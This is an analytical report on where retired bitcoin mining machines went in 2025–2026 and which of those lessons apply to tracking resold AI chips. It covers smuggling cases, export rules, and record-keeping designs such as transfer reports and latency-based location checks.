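An owner paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity could run S19s at a profit in the summer of 2025 but was losing money on them by November. Older models usually leave the network because they become unprofitable, according to the data company Glassnode.

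News reports from that winter blamed miners' low income. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) described operators scaling back as the hash price hit a record low, and Tangermann reported early in 2026 that companies were unplugging machines as bitcoin's price fell. *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction* (nicosmid, 2026) argues instead that the main cause was companies moving money and power into AI.

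Low income affected all miners, while most of the well-known AI conversions were at listed companies, so comparing listed miners with the rest of the network could help separate the two causes. Listed miners shrank faster, but this result depends heavily on Cango, which entered bitcoin mining in late 2024. TheEnergyMag estimates that Cango's hash rate fell from 44.8 to 16.5 EH/s. The other listed miners shrank by only 6.5%, less than the rest of the network.

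Cango lost 28 EH/s because it was shutting down inefficient machines, moving others to cheaper regions and leasing out hash rate. The leased machines may never have stopped running. Cango was also raising money for AI, but AI didn't directly displace all of the lost hash rate.

The effect of AI is clearer at companies that said they were clearing sites for it. In the first quarter of 2026, TheEnergyMag's hashrate estimates fell by 7.1 EH/s for IREN, 5.4 for Cipher Digital and 5.0 for Keel, a total of 17.5 EH/s, or about 90,000 to 175,000 machines. Some of those machines might have stopped anyway, since a company choosing which mine to demolish has good reason to start with one that is losing money.

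Other events also reduced the network's hash rate. Strikes on Iran cut power to an estimated 427,000 machines, and the country's hash rate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s, according to Particle News. The listed miners may have lost as many machines, but the Iranian machines had only a seventh of the computing power. They averaged about 16 TH/s each, so they were probably very old.

Bitcoin's hash rate then recovered some of its loss while miners were still turning their sites over to AI. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) reports a 30-day average close to 1,100 EH/s in late October, about 13% above July. The level is uncertain, because *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) gives about 868 EH/s for late July, and a 13% rise from there would reach only about 980 EH/s.

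The growth could have come partly from displaced machines restarting elsewhere and partly from new machines. Coin Metrics' method might distinguish old models from new ones, but it would not show which machines had moved.

### What the companies' accounts show

Cipher shut its Black Pearl mine in February 2026 to convert it for AI. It then listed $30.8 million of mining machines as "held for sale", an accounting category for assets a company expects to sell, usually within a year. If these machines account for the 5.4 EH/s drop in Cipher's average hashrate that quarter, the company valued them at about $5.70 per TH/s, or $540 for a machine as fast as an S19. The true value per machine was probably lower, because Black Pearl ran for part of the quarter, so the drop in the average understates the mine's capacity.

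Cipher also provides the clearest example of a named buyer. In February it sold its 49% stake in a joint mining venture in West Texas to Canaan, which makes mining machines. Canaan also took 6,840 Avalon A15 Pros, its own brand, and added them to its own mining operation, nicosmid reports. At 200 TH/s each, they would supply about 1.4 EH/s, less than 3% of the listed miners' net loss of hashrate.

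TeraWulf owned about 54,100 mining machines on 31 March 2026, but only about 35,500 were running. The other 18,600 were under maintenance, awaiting disposal or on standby as spares. TeraWulf reported these as a single group, so its figures don't show how many were awaiting disposal.

Core Scientific wrote down its mining equipment by $151.6 million in the first quarter, and IREN recorded a $140.4 million write-down, mostly for retired mining hardware. A write-down means a company now expects to get less from its machines than their value in its accounts. It doesn't show that the machines have left the company, and Core Scientific was still mining with some of its fleet months later.

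Companies can also have large numbers of idle machines for reasons that have little to do with AI. American Bitcoin announced in March 2026 that a purchase of new machines would bring its fleet to 89,242 machines with 28.1 EH/s, but that only 58,999 of them, with 25.0 EH/s, would be operational. The remaining 30,243 averaged about 102 TH/s, and the company's efficiency figures imply that they used about 31 J/TH, similar to an S19. They made up a third of the fleet but only 11% of its hash rate. American Bitcoin was expanding its mining business at the time, so it had probably left them off because they were inefficient.

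### What a used machine was worth

New machines became much cheaper, which limits what anyone will pay for an old one. Bitmain cut its prices in December 2025. *Bitmain just slashed mining rig prices* cites about $4 per TH/s for the S19 XP+ Hydro, which uses about 19 J/TH, a little over half as much electricity per guess as an S19.

American Bitcoin got a different kind of discount on new Bitmain machines by pledging bitcoin as payment, which the two companies valued at more than $125,900 per coin, far above the market price. According to TheEnergyMag's *American Bitcoin Secured Bitmain Miners at Implied 44% Discount Using BTC Collateral* (2026), American Bitcoin has about two years to reclaim the coins by paying cash, or it can let Bitmain keep them if bitcoin stays cheap.

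Evidence on used prices is much weaker. MetaTrader's *The Hardware Trap* found old S19s listed on the trading site Alibaba for as little as $99, or about $1 per TH/s. That asking price could be for a damaged machine, or it could be a fake price meant to attract buyers, like those listed on Xianyu in 2022. D-Central describes a flood of used machines and a price crash, but it sells mining hardware and has an interest in persuading home miners that this is a good time to buy.

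Still, $99 is a believable price for a working S19. The machine uses 78 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and, at a hash price of $25.70, earns about $2.44. The table shows how long a buyer would take to recover the purchase price, ignoring shipping.

| Electricity price | Daily profit | Time to recover $99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents per kWh | $0.88 | Less than 4 months |
| 3 cents | $0.10 | More than 2½ years |
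| 5 cents | −$1.46 | Never |

Only buyers with extremely cheap power would want the machine, and they would also have to pay to ship it. At the 2021 rate of about $142, air freight from China to the United States would now cost more than the machine. Shipping by sea is cheaper, but the low value of old machines makes it more likely that owners will store them, strip them for parts or scrap them. There is no count of machines that ended up this way.

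### Where did they go?

Companies say little about where their displaced machines go. TheEnergyMag reports that Cango was moving capacity to lower-cost regions but doesn't name them. CleanSpark executives said the company might eventually sell or relocate its older machines once its AI sites were fully operational.

According to BlockEden.xyz's *The Great Miner Pivot* (2026), countries including Ethiopia, Paraguay, Kazakhstan and Russia are absorbing the hash rate that US-listed companies give up. These are plausible destinations for used machines, since old machines need cheap power. But a country's hash rate can also grow because miners there buy new machines, so the growth alone doesn't show that used machines arrived from the US.

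According to Particle News, Paraguay has about 4.3% of the world's bitcoin mining and Ethiopia has 2.5%. On a network of 1,000 EH/s, that is 43 and 25 EH/s. If the two countries had absorbed all 49.3 EH/s that the listed miners lost, those machines would make up nearly three quarters of their combined fleets. They may have taken some of the machines, but many others must have gone to other buyers, storage or scrap.

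Some mines changed owners. Keel sold one Paraguayan site to HIVE in 2025 and then agreed to sell another for up to $30 million, according to DL News. Machines sold with a working mine can stay where they are, in which case there is no shipment for customs to record.

Customs data are also of little help in tracing the machines that did move. A used machine sent from Texas to Paraguay would not appear in the Chinese export records that Komaromi and colleagues studied. American export statistics could include it, but probably under a general heading for computers.

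### A fleet that has to move

The largest documented removal was still under way in early December 2026. American Bitcoin keeps most of its machines at sites belonging to Hut 8, its majority owner. Hut 8 wants the space for AI and has told American Bitcoin to remove machines that provide 14.9 of its 25.0 EH/s there, according to CoinLab's *American Bitcoin to get up to $460M from Hut 8* (2026). At the average speed of American Bitcoin's operational fleet, that is about 35,000 machines. Hut 8 served the notice on 27 November, and Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026) reports a 45-day deadline, so the machines would have to be out by about 11 January 2027.

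American Bitcoin expects Hut 8 to pay it about $243.4 million for giving up this space, mostly in monthly payments over three years. That is about $16 for each TH/s it has to move, four times the price per TH/s of Bitmain's discounted S19 XP+ Hydro. At $1 to $4 per TH/s, all the computing power that listed miners lost in the first half of the year would be worth about $50 million to $200 million, less than Hut 8 is paying to empty part of its own sites.

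These machines are much more likely to be redeployed than old S19s. They use about 14 J/TH on average, so they can still make a profit with power at 7 cents. American Bitcoin will keep them, and the deal lets it move them to places with cheaper electricity, according to CP24's *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). Reports of the deal don't include the new locations. American Bitcoin reports its owned and operational fleets separately, so investors should be able to see how many of the machines are running again.

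Many other miners are giving investors less information. TheEnergyMag (2025) found that listed companies' monthly updates once covered more than 34% of the world's bitcoin production. By November 2025, MARA and Cipher had skipped their October figures and Core Scientific appeared to have stopped publishing monthly updates. Companies still publish quarterly accounts, but one that leaves mining will have no bitcoin production to report and a hash rate of zero, whether its old machines are in Ethiopia, in storage or scrapped.

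## Which lessons carry over to AI chips, and which do not?

Of the three claims about mining hardware, the one about borders carries over best to AI chips. A used AI server is worth far more than it costs to ship by air, and US prosecutors allege that about half a billion dollars' worth of new servers reached China within weeks in 2025. The claim about missing records carries over worst. Five companies own most AI computing power, many other chips are collateral for loans, and no event like The Merge has pushed all owners to sell at once.

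### Two readings of the mining precedent

One reason to expect AI chips to scatter is how quickly some ASIC miners left China. They had only one use, yet some were mining abroad within three months of the 2021 ban. AI chips have many uses, so they should attract more buyers. A seller could split a fleet among hundreds of buyers, because an eight-chip server works on its own. Export controls could make the scattering worse, since buyers who cannot legally get new chips will pay the most for used ones, and an owner who needs cash quickly may not vet them carefully.

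One reason to expect AI chips to stay put is that they are harder to run than mining machines. Almost anyone with a suitable socket and cheap power could run an old Antminer. A used H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts of reliable power, strong cooling and staff who can maintain it, and most organisations that have all this already own AI chips. Lenders can also block a sale, Nvidia can refuse to support the server, and the seller may need an export licence. If an AI cloud failed, its chips might well change owners without leaving the building, much as Genesis's mining machines did when SWI bought the company.

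### Comparing the hardware

In early 2026 a used server with eight H100s cost roughly $150,000 to $180,000, according to *Used GPUs for AI* by Philpot, who works for the mining company Luxor. That is about $19,000 to $22,500 per chip. The table compares the three kinds of hardware.

| | Ethereum's graphics cards | Bitcoin's ASIC miners | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used price | $177–812 in October 2022 | As little as $99 for an S19 in 2026 | About $19,000–22,500 for an H100 in early 2026 |
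| Owners | Unknown, probably a great many | Listed companies ran a third of the network in mid-2026 | Five companies owned 71% of computing power at the end of 2025 |
| Weight | 1–2 kg per card | About 15 kg per S19 Pro | 130 kg per eight-chip server, 1.36 tonnes per 72-chip rack |
| Cooling | Fans | Mostly fans | Fans in older servers, liquid in the newest racks |
| Fast links between chips | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for training and for running large models |
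| Maker's support | Rarely needed | Independent firms do repairs | Useful, but some buyers go without |
| Loans secured on the hardware | Rare | Some | Common outside the richest companies |
| Export limits | Few | Mainly tariffs | US licences for China and many other places |
| Demand when owners sell | Weak in 2022 | Strong in 2021, weak in 2026 | Strong in 2026, unknown in a slump |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024. They also dominate purchases of new chips, since Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. A government could learn a lot about AI chips by asking just these five companies. But when one of them replaces a generation of hardware, it could put more chips on the market than any bankrupt cloud provider.

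The remaining owners also hold a substantial share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. If the five companies had 71% of it, everyone else had the equivalent of more than 4 million H100s, roughly ten times the theoretical computing power of all the graphics cards that mined Ethereum.

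Links between chips matter less for resale than one might expect, because an H100 server already includes them. Its eight chips have fast connections to one another and 640 GB of memory in total, according to Nvidia's guide to the DGX H100. At two bytes per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 300 billion parameters, less some working space. A single used server can therefore run a large model, which a lone mining card cannot. Training one would take many servers, though, and the buyer would have to find the network equipment separately.

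Some Chinese institutions have been looking for restricted hardware. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade, lists tenders and contracts for it in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). One entry includes an Nvidia switch for connecting servers. In another, a state-owned telecoms institute awarded a contract for just four A100s, the generation before the H100, to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

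Used servers break down, which makes the maker's support valuable. Philpot cites Meta's record of 148 GPU failures among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training. That is about 6% a year, although Philpot puts the annual rate at 9%. At 6%, a server with eight chips has roughly a 40% chance of at least one failure in a year. Nvidia has said it will not service or support servers that reached China illegally, according to Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown*. Buyers there still pay far more than the US price, so the threat doesn't deter all of them. Workshops that can add memory to gaming cards can probably do some repairs on AI chips as well.

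Loans are a more reliable obstacle to resale while they last, because lenders can refuse to let a borrower sell. But if the borrower stops paying, lenders could become the most eager sellers, because they want their money back.

### How much do 100,000 AI chips weigh?

In servers of eight, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. Each weighs about 130 kg, so the total is

12,500 × 130.45 kg ≈ 1,630 tonnes.

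Packaging raises each server's weight to 170 kg, according to Nvidia's datasheet (2024), and the total to about 2,130 tonnes. A large cargo plane carries around 100 tonnes, so moving all the servers would take about 21 flights.

The flights would cost about $20 million at $9.37 per kilogram, the rate a Chinese logistics company advertised to miners in 2021. The servers would be worth about $2.1 billion at $165,000 each, so freight would cost about 1% of their value, compared with more than 100% for a $99 Antminer. Weight is therefore a much better reason to leave an old ASIC miner where it is than to leave an AI server.

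Sellers could also ship the chips without most of the server, though buyers would then have to supply the rest. The board that holds eight H100s weighs 24 kg, according to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, so the boards for 100,000 chips would weigh 300 tonnes and fit on about three planes. Some people do trade boards like this. Philpot found a used one with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500.

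Newer systems come in much bigger pieces. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. Putting 100,000 chips in such racks takes 1,389 racks weighing about 1,890 tonnes, not much more than the H100 servers. If each new chip does the work of 2.3 H100s, as at Denton, about 600 racks weighing 820 tonnes would match 100,000 H100s.

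Flying these racks is therefore no harder for a given amount of computing power, but finding somewhere to run them is harder. Nvidia describes the successor model as fully liquid-cooled, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one platform. A buyer needs liquid cooling and enough power in one place for the whole rack. A seller who broke it up would lose the links between most of the chips, which provide much of its value.

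Even the older servers need a lot of electricity. At full power, 12,500 of them draw about 128 megawatts, almost half the capacity of Core Scientific's Denton site, which took twenty months to convert. If a hundred data centres bought 125 servers each, each data centre would need only about 1.3 megawatts. Chips from one large cluster can therefore restart faster if they are spread across many sites, though they would then be much less useful for training a single large model.

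### What do used AI chips sell for?

Published prices for the A100, which came out in 2020, differ by a factor of ten. The table converts each to a price per chip.

| Source of the price | Date | Price per A100 |
|---|---|---|
| eBay listing for a board with eight chips | Early 2026 | About $1,800 |
| A dealer's estimate | April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 |
| eBay listing for a whole cluster | October 2026 | About $6,200, servers included |
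| Commercial listings | Early 2026 | $7,800–18,900 |
| Price displayed by a marketplace | 2026 | $9,490 |
| Server in China, assuming eight chips | June 2026 | Up to about $10,250 |

The first and fourth rows come from Philpot. The dealer is Standard Mobile Company, whose *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) gives no source for the estimate. The marketplace price comes from Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, which labels some of its figures as illustrative. The Chinese price comes from James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026), which reported that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

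These prices vary partly because the A100 came with either 40 or 80 GB of memory and a bare board is worth less than a working server. But most of them are asking prices, and nobody publishes a record of completed sales like the eBay averages that Tom's Hardware collected for gaming cards. The value of a used A100 in 2026 is therefore harder to establish than that of a used RTX 3080 in 2022.

The H100's price has already fallen substantially without a mass sale. Philpot reports that used H100s fetched up to $50,000 in mid-2024, when chips were scarce, and that by early 2026 the price per chip in a used server was 55 to 63% lower. The RTX 3080's price fell by a similar 65% between January and October 2022. A drop this large can evidently happen because supply catches up with demand, so it is poor evidence that owners are dumping their hardware.

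Since then, old chips have become more valuable again. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get enough new chips were reportedly turning to old ones. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) reported that the B200, from the generation after the H100's, was selling for more than at its launch a year earlier. An owner selling in the autumn of 2026 would have found plenty of interested buyers, unlike Ethereum miners in the autumn of 2022.

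### How deep is the secondary market?

The best argument that the market is shallow comes from *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by Mihir Kshirsagar of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. He was responding to Nvidia's argument that old chips keep their value because they move on to less demanding work. Kshirsagar argues that this holds only if there are enough buyers for the old chips, those buyers absorb each generation before the next arrives, and rental prices show strong demand.

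He doubts all three. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had passed $115 billion a year, and the organisations that might buy old chips had not grown nearly as fast. Many businesses rent AI services and do not need their own servers. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so he thinks they are largely the same companies as the sellers.

The note's evidence on rental prices is out of date. It cites a rate of $2.10 an hour for the H100 in December 2025 and concludes that renters were paying little more than the cost of keeping the chips running. The September 2026 rate was more than 50% higher, though it came from a different price index. Even $2.10 was far more than the cost of electricity. An H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for each chip costs at most about 13 cents an hour. Buildings, networks and staff cost money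 too, but rents would have to fall very far before owners saved money by switching their H100s off.

Old bitcoin mining machines are worth running only on very cheap power, but electricity is such a small part of an H100's costs that its owner has little reason to send it to Paraguay or Ethiopia. Used AI chips are more likely to go where there are customers, spare data-centre space or gaps in export controls.

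Kshirsagar's point about buyers and sellers is harder to dismiss. During a shortage, companies with spare space are happy to buy chips, which can hide the problem. If demand for AI fell, those same companies would have idle chips of their own.

Estimates of the market's size don't settle the matter. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, again without a source. That would be less than 2% of two years of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the rate in the Princeton note. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s and said that requests ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Those requests may not lead to sales, and the same buyer may ask several sellers, as miners probably did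 when they applied for space in Russia.

There is no well-documented case of a failed AI cloud selling off a large fleet. The closest example is a cluster of 9,600 A100s in 300 racks, which the reseller Core 4 Solutions listed on eBay for $59.7 million in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes the hardware as decommissioned, which could mean its owner was simply upgrading. The public listing showed how many chips were for sale and who was selling them, but not whether anyone bought them or where they went.

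### Smuggling to China

Smuggling cases are the best evidence that AI servers can cross borders in bulk even when the law forbids it. The largest case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers between 2024 and 2025 on the defendants' instructions. At least $510 million worth of them allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

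If those servers cost $250,000 to $500,000 each, there were 1,000 to 2,000 of them, holding 8,000 to 16,000 chips. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would imply fewer and more expensive ones. Either way, this was quick compared with Bit Digital, which needed about six months to get the last of its mining machines from China to North America, even though it could move them legally.

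One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants across five U.S. prosecutions. It also reports a Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips.

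These cases mostly involve new servers, not used ones. They show that shipping and selling AI servers is feasible, but a bankrupt cloud's old chips would start in a different place, with different people watching them. The cases also include only the schemes that prosecutors discovered, so they give a minimum, not an estimate of the total.

Prices offer a rough check on how open the border is. If traders could move servers freely, the price difference between two countries would stay close to the cost of moving them:

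price abroad − price at home ≈ freight + taxes + the cost of legal risk.

In April 2026, a B300 server cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026). Air freight would explain about $1,600 of the $450,000 gap if the server weighed as much as the H100 model. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* reported that traders later told the *Financial Times* the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, or five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

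Some of the increase came from strong demand in China, but demand was strong in the United States too. The widening gap suggests that enforcement made it harder to smuggle servers into China, and sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* blamed a crackdown on smuggling for the shortage. The wider gap also gives smugglers a much bigger reward for each server that gets through. Ferreira reports that restricted chips were still openly for sale in Shenzhen.

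Chips can also reach new holders through companies that look like ordinary American customers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A lease can give another company use of a chip without changing who owns it, so sales records would miss the transfer.

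### What could release many chips at once?

The Merge ended Ethereum mining for everyone at once. AI chips can do many kinds of work, so no comparable event could make them all useless overnight, and a mass sale would need some other cause.

The release of a new generation of chips is the most predictable cause of resale, but it leads to sales slowly. In September 2026, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. If each B200 used as much power as a chip in the 120-kilowatt rack, it would earn about $4.05 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $2.57 for an H100. A company that has run out of power can therefore earn over 50% more from the same power by replacing its H100s with B200s, but a company with spare power can add B200s and keep its H100s.

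Owners also retire chips at very different ages. Microsoft Azure kept some GPUs for seven to nine years, according to Philpot, while Amazon now expects some of its servers to last five. Philpot expects today's enormous purchases to reach the secondary market between 2028 and 2030, so governments can anticipate what could be a very large wave of resales.

An insolvency would be more sudden and could involve a fleet as large as CoreWeave's. But the chips would probably be worth more in a working data centre with paying customers than removed and packed up, so creditors would have good reason to look for a buyer who would keep them there. Creditors would be more likely to break up the fleet if the customers had also left.

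A financing squeeze could lead to sales. Suppose a cloud company borrows 70% of the price of a $300,000 server and repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years it owes $126,000. If the used server is worth $165,000, the lender could recover the full balance by selling it. If the price drops by a quarter, to about $124,000, a sale would no longer repay the loan. Lenders who expect prices to keep falling would then want to sell quickly, and their sales would push prices down further. But as long as the cloud company's customers keep paying, it can repay the loan whatever the server is worth.

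A squeeze began in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. A fall in share prices does not itself put used chips on the market. At first it could make them scarcer, because companies that struggle to raise money will order fewer new chips and keep their old ones longer. The danger would come later, if AI companies that rely on investors' money could no longer pay their cloud bills. That would hit many chip owners at once and remove many of the buyers, as the 2022 coin crash did in the graphics card market.

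New laws could also force a change by a fixed date, as China's mining ban did. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Those already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers, would reach it.

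A data centre that lost its Chinese customers might want to sell its chips, but the same rule makes that harder by requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. The restriction on supplying Chinese companies also binds later holders who had no part in the original sale. China's ban gave miners a reason to leave and did little to stop them from taking their machines abroad, whereas the American rule could leave owners with chips that they cannot use as planned or easily move.

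### How well does each claim transfer?

The lesson that carries over best is that hardware crosses borders easily, though "easily" is too strong where export controls apply. AI servers are worth far more per kilogram than mining machines, and price gaps between countries give traders a much bigger reason to move them. The alleged shipments to China suggest that large numbers can cross within weeks. Export controls make crossing slower, riskier and more expensive, but most international sales don't involve China, and used servers face fewer obstacles outside the restricted countries.

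The lesson about speed carries over only in part. A company or a data centre full of chips can change owners within months, and a few hundred servers can be resold quickly while chips are scarce. Selling 100,000 chips during a slump would be harder, because the buyers would need 128 megawatts of suitable space and might be trying to sell chips themselves. Mining gives little reassurance that such a sale would be quick, because although Ethereum's cards stopped mining it within days, nobody knows how long they took to reach new owners.

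The claim that hardware leaves no record carries over least well to AI chips. Most AI chips belong to a few very large companies, many of the rest are collateral for loans, and exporters need licences to ship them to some destinations. None of this was true of the typical graphics card used to mine Ethereum. The narrower claim, that records are scattered and nobody combines them in time, applies much better. In August 2025, for example, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in Southeast Asia that prosecutors say had already gone to China. Many Chinese technology companies also avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books, according to The Standard, so even an accurate list of owners could miss the companies that use the chips.

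## What kind of record would have caught these transfers?

No single kind of record would have tracked mining hardware in all three episodes. Reports of every sale, combined with machines that could confirm their own location, would have captured much of what large companies did in 2021 and 2026. Almost nothing would have tracked Ethereum's graphics cards, because they had too many owners and no government knew who most of those owners were.

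AI chips have far fewer owners, so the same records would work better for them. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. But a chip's location doesn't show who owns it, so these checks could miss many resales.

### Six designs and three episodes

The table shows what each kind of record would have contained if it had already existed and large companies had complied. A transfer report gives the seller, the buyer and the serial numbers. A location check is a signal from the machine that shows roughly where it is.

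| Record | China, 2021 | After The Merge, 2022 | Removals in 2026 | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's list of first buyers | Whoever bought the machines new | Mostly distributors and card makers | Whoever bought the machines new | At the first resale, or at the shop for many graphics cards |
| Report of each transfer | Bit Digital's sale of 11,000 machines, but not the machines it moved abroad | Sales by companies and brokers, few by individuals | Canaan's 6,840 machines from Cipher, but not American Bitcoin's move | At the first sale that nobody reports |
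| Register of operators or large sites | Mines closing in China, and arrivals only in countries with a register | Large farms closing | Mines closing or shrinking | At the site's gate |
| Customs records | Legal exports and the first country they reached | Some bulk exports, mixed with other graphics cards | Exports, probably under a general heading for computers | After the first border, with nothing on domestic sales |
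| Lenders' claims | Machines that secured a loan | Very few cards | Machines that still secured a loan | When the borrower repays or the lender allows a sale |
| Location checks | Machines restarting abroad or still running in China | Rough location of cards still in use | Machines restarting elsewhere | When the owner switches the machine off, with nothing on who owns it |

### Why the trails end where they do

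A list of first buyers costs almost nothing to keep, because the maker already needs it to send invoices. But after Bit Digital sold its 11,000 machines in 2021, the list would still have shown whoever bought them new. An investigator could have traced the machines from there only if every later owner had kept a receipt.

Bit Digital's fleet also shows why a record needs to cover both sales and moves. Transfer reports would have named the buyers of those 11,000 machines but left out the 14,500 that were part of the company's move to the United States, because their owner hadn't changed. Customs records would have included the 14,500 and missed any of the 11,000 that stayed in China.

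In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposes requiring anyone who starts a transaction to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security within a month. The rule would apply when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location and a foreign company or place is involved. The relevant export category includes whole computers, so the threshold's effect depends on what counts as an item. If a server is one item, a company could sell 100 servers containing 800 chips without reporting it.

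The reporting deadline also matters, because under a one-month deadline the first notices of the alleged Super Micro shipments in spring 2025 could have arrived after the last servers had left.

Transfer reports would also miss the sale of a whole company, such as SWI's takeover of Genesis Digital Assets, unless the rule covered changes in who controls the owner.

After The Merge, the main difficulty would have been getting small sellers to report. Brokers who bought whole mining farms could easily have reported their purchases, since they already kept records, but someone selling three cards online had no reason to fill in a government form. eBay could have reported sales on its users' behalf, but it couldn't have known which cards had been used for mining.

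The coverage of a register of large sites depends heavily on its size threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 1 megawatt as a possible threshold for registering data centres, which it equates to about 1,000 H100s. The same power runs about 300 Antminer S19s or nearly 7,000 Ethereum mining cards. Such a register would have included industrial bitcoin mines but very few of the people who mined Ethereum at home.

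A host such as Hut 8 can count machines as they leave, but its register entry wouldn't show where they went. To match a departure with an arrival, officials would need serial numbers from both sites. If the sites were in different countries, the two governments would have to share them.

Lenders can keep detailed records while a loan lasts, but a lender that seizes and sells the hardware has no reason to track the buyer.

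### What a location check can prove

The most promising kind of location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server sends a request, the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. The chip can be no further away than

d = v × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in fibre-optic cable. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 km. Slow connections can make a chip seem further away than it is, but they can't make it seem closer.

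A response-time test would have exposed the proxies that probably inflated Germany's share on the Cambridge map in August 2021. Sichuan is more than 7,000 km from Germany, so a reply from there takes at least 70 milliseconds. A machine in Sichuan could not have replied to a German server within 10 milliseconds, whatever proxy it used.

A transferred machine might not have responded to a location check, but neither does a machine that is switched off, as thousands of TeraWulf's were in March 2026. When a machine doesn't respond, the check cannot distinguish a stolen machine from a spare one on a shelf, so somebody has to go and look.

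*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without that knowledge, a check that placed a chip in Malaysia would not reveal that it should be in Texas.

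### How many reports would officials receive?

The number of transfer reports per month is

notices = N × k / (b × m)

where N is the number of chips or cards, k is how many times each one changes hands, b is how many each notice covers, and m is the number of months.

If all 20 million Ethereum cards had been resold once in six months, with one notice each, officials would have received about 3.3 million notices a month. That is probably far too high, since many owners kept their cards, but it shows the scale of the problem. Nearly all the notices would have come from sales of single cards. If half the cards had first gone to brokers in lots of 100, those purchases would have added only about 17,000 notices a month.

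Selling 100,000 AI chips over six months in 12,500 eight-chip servers, one server per sale, would produce about 2,080 notices a month. If a hundred data centres instead bought 125 servers each, with one notice per deal, there would be about 17 a month.

If an official spent ten minutes on each notice, processing notices for the graphics cards would have taken about 3,500 full-time staff, while processing them for AI servers sold one at a time would take two. The Bureau of Industry and Security had about 550 staff in total in 2023, according to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023). Software could do much of the work in either case, but it would not have made millions of private sellers file notices.

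Officials would also need to check that the reports were true. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests random audits, on the ground that a data centre able to train an advanced model needs so many chips that inspectors don't have to check every one. The chance of finding at least one missing server is roughly

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

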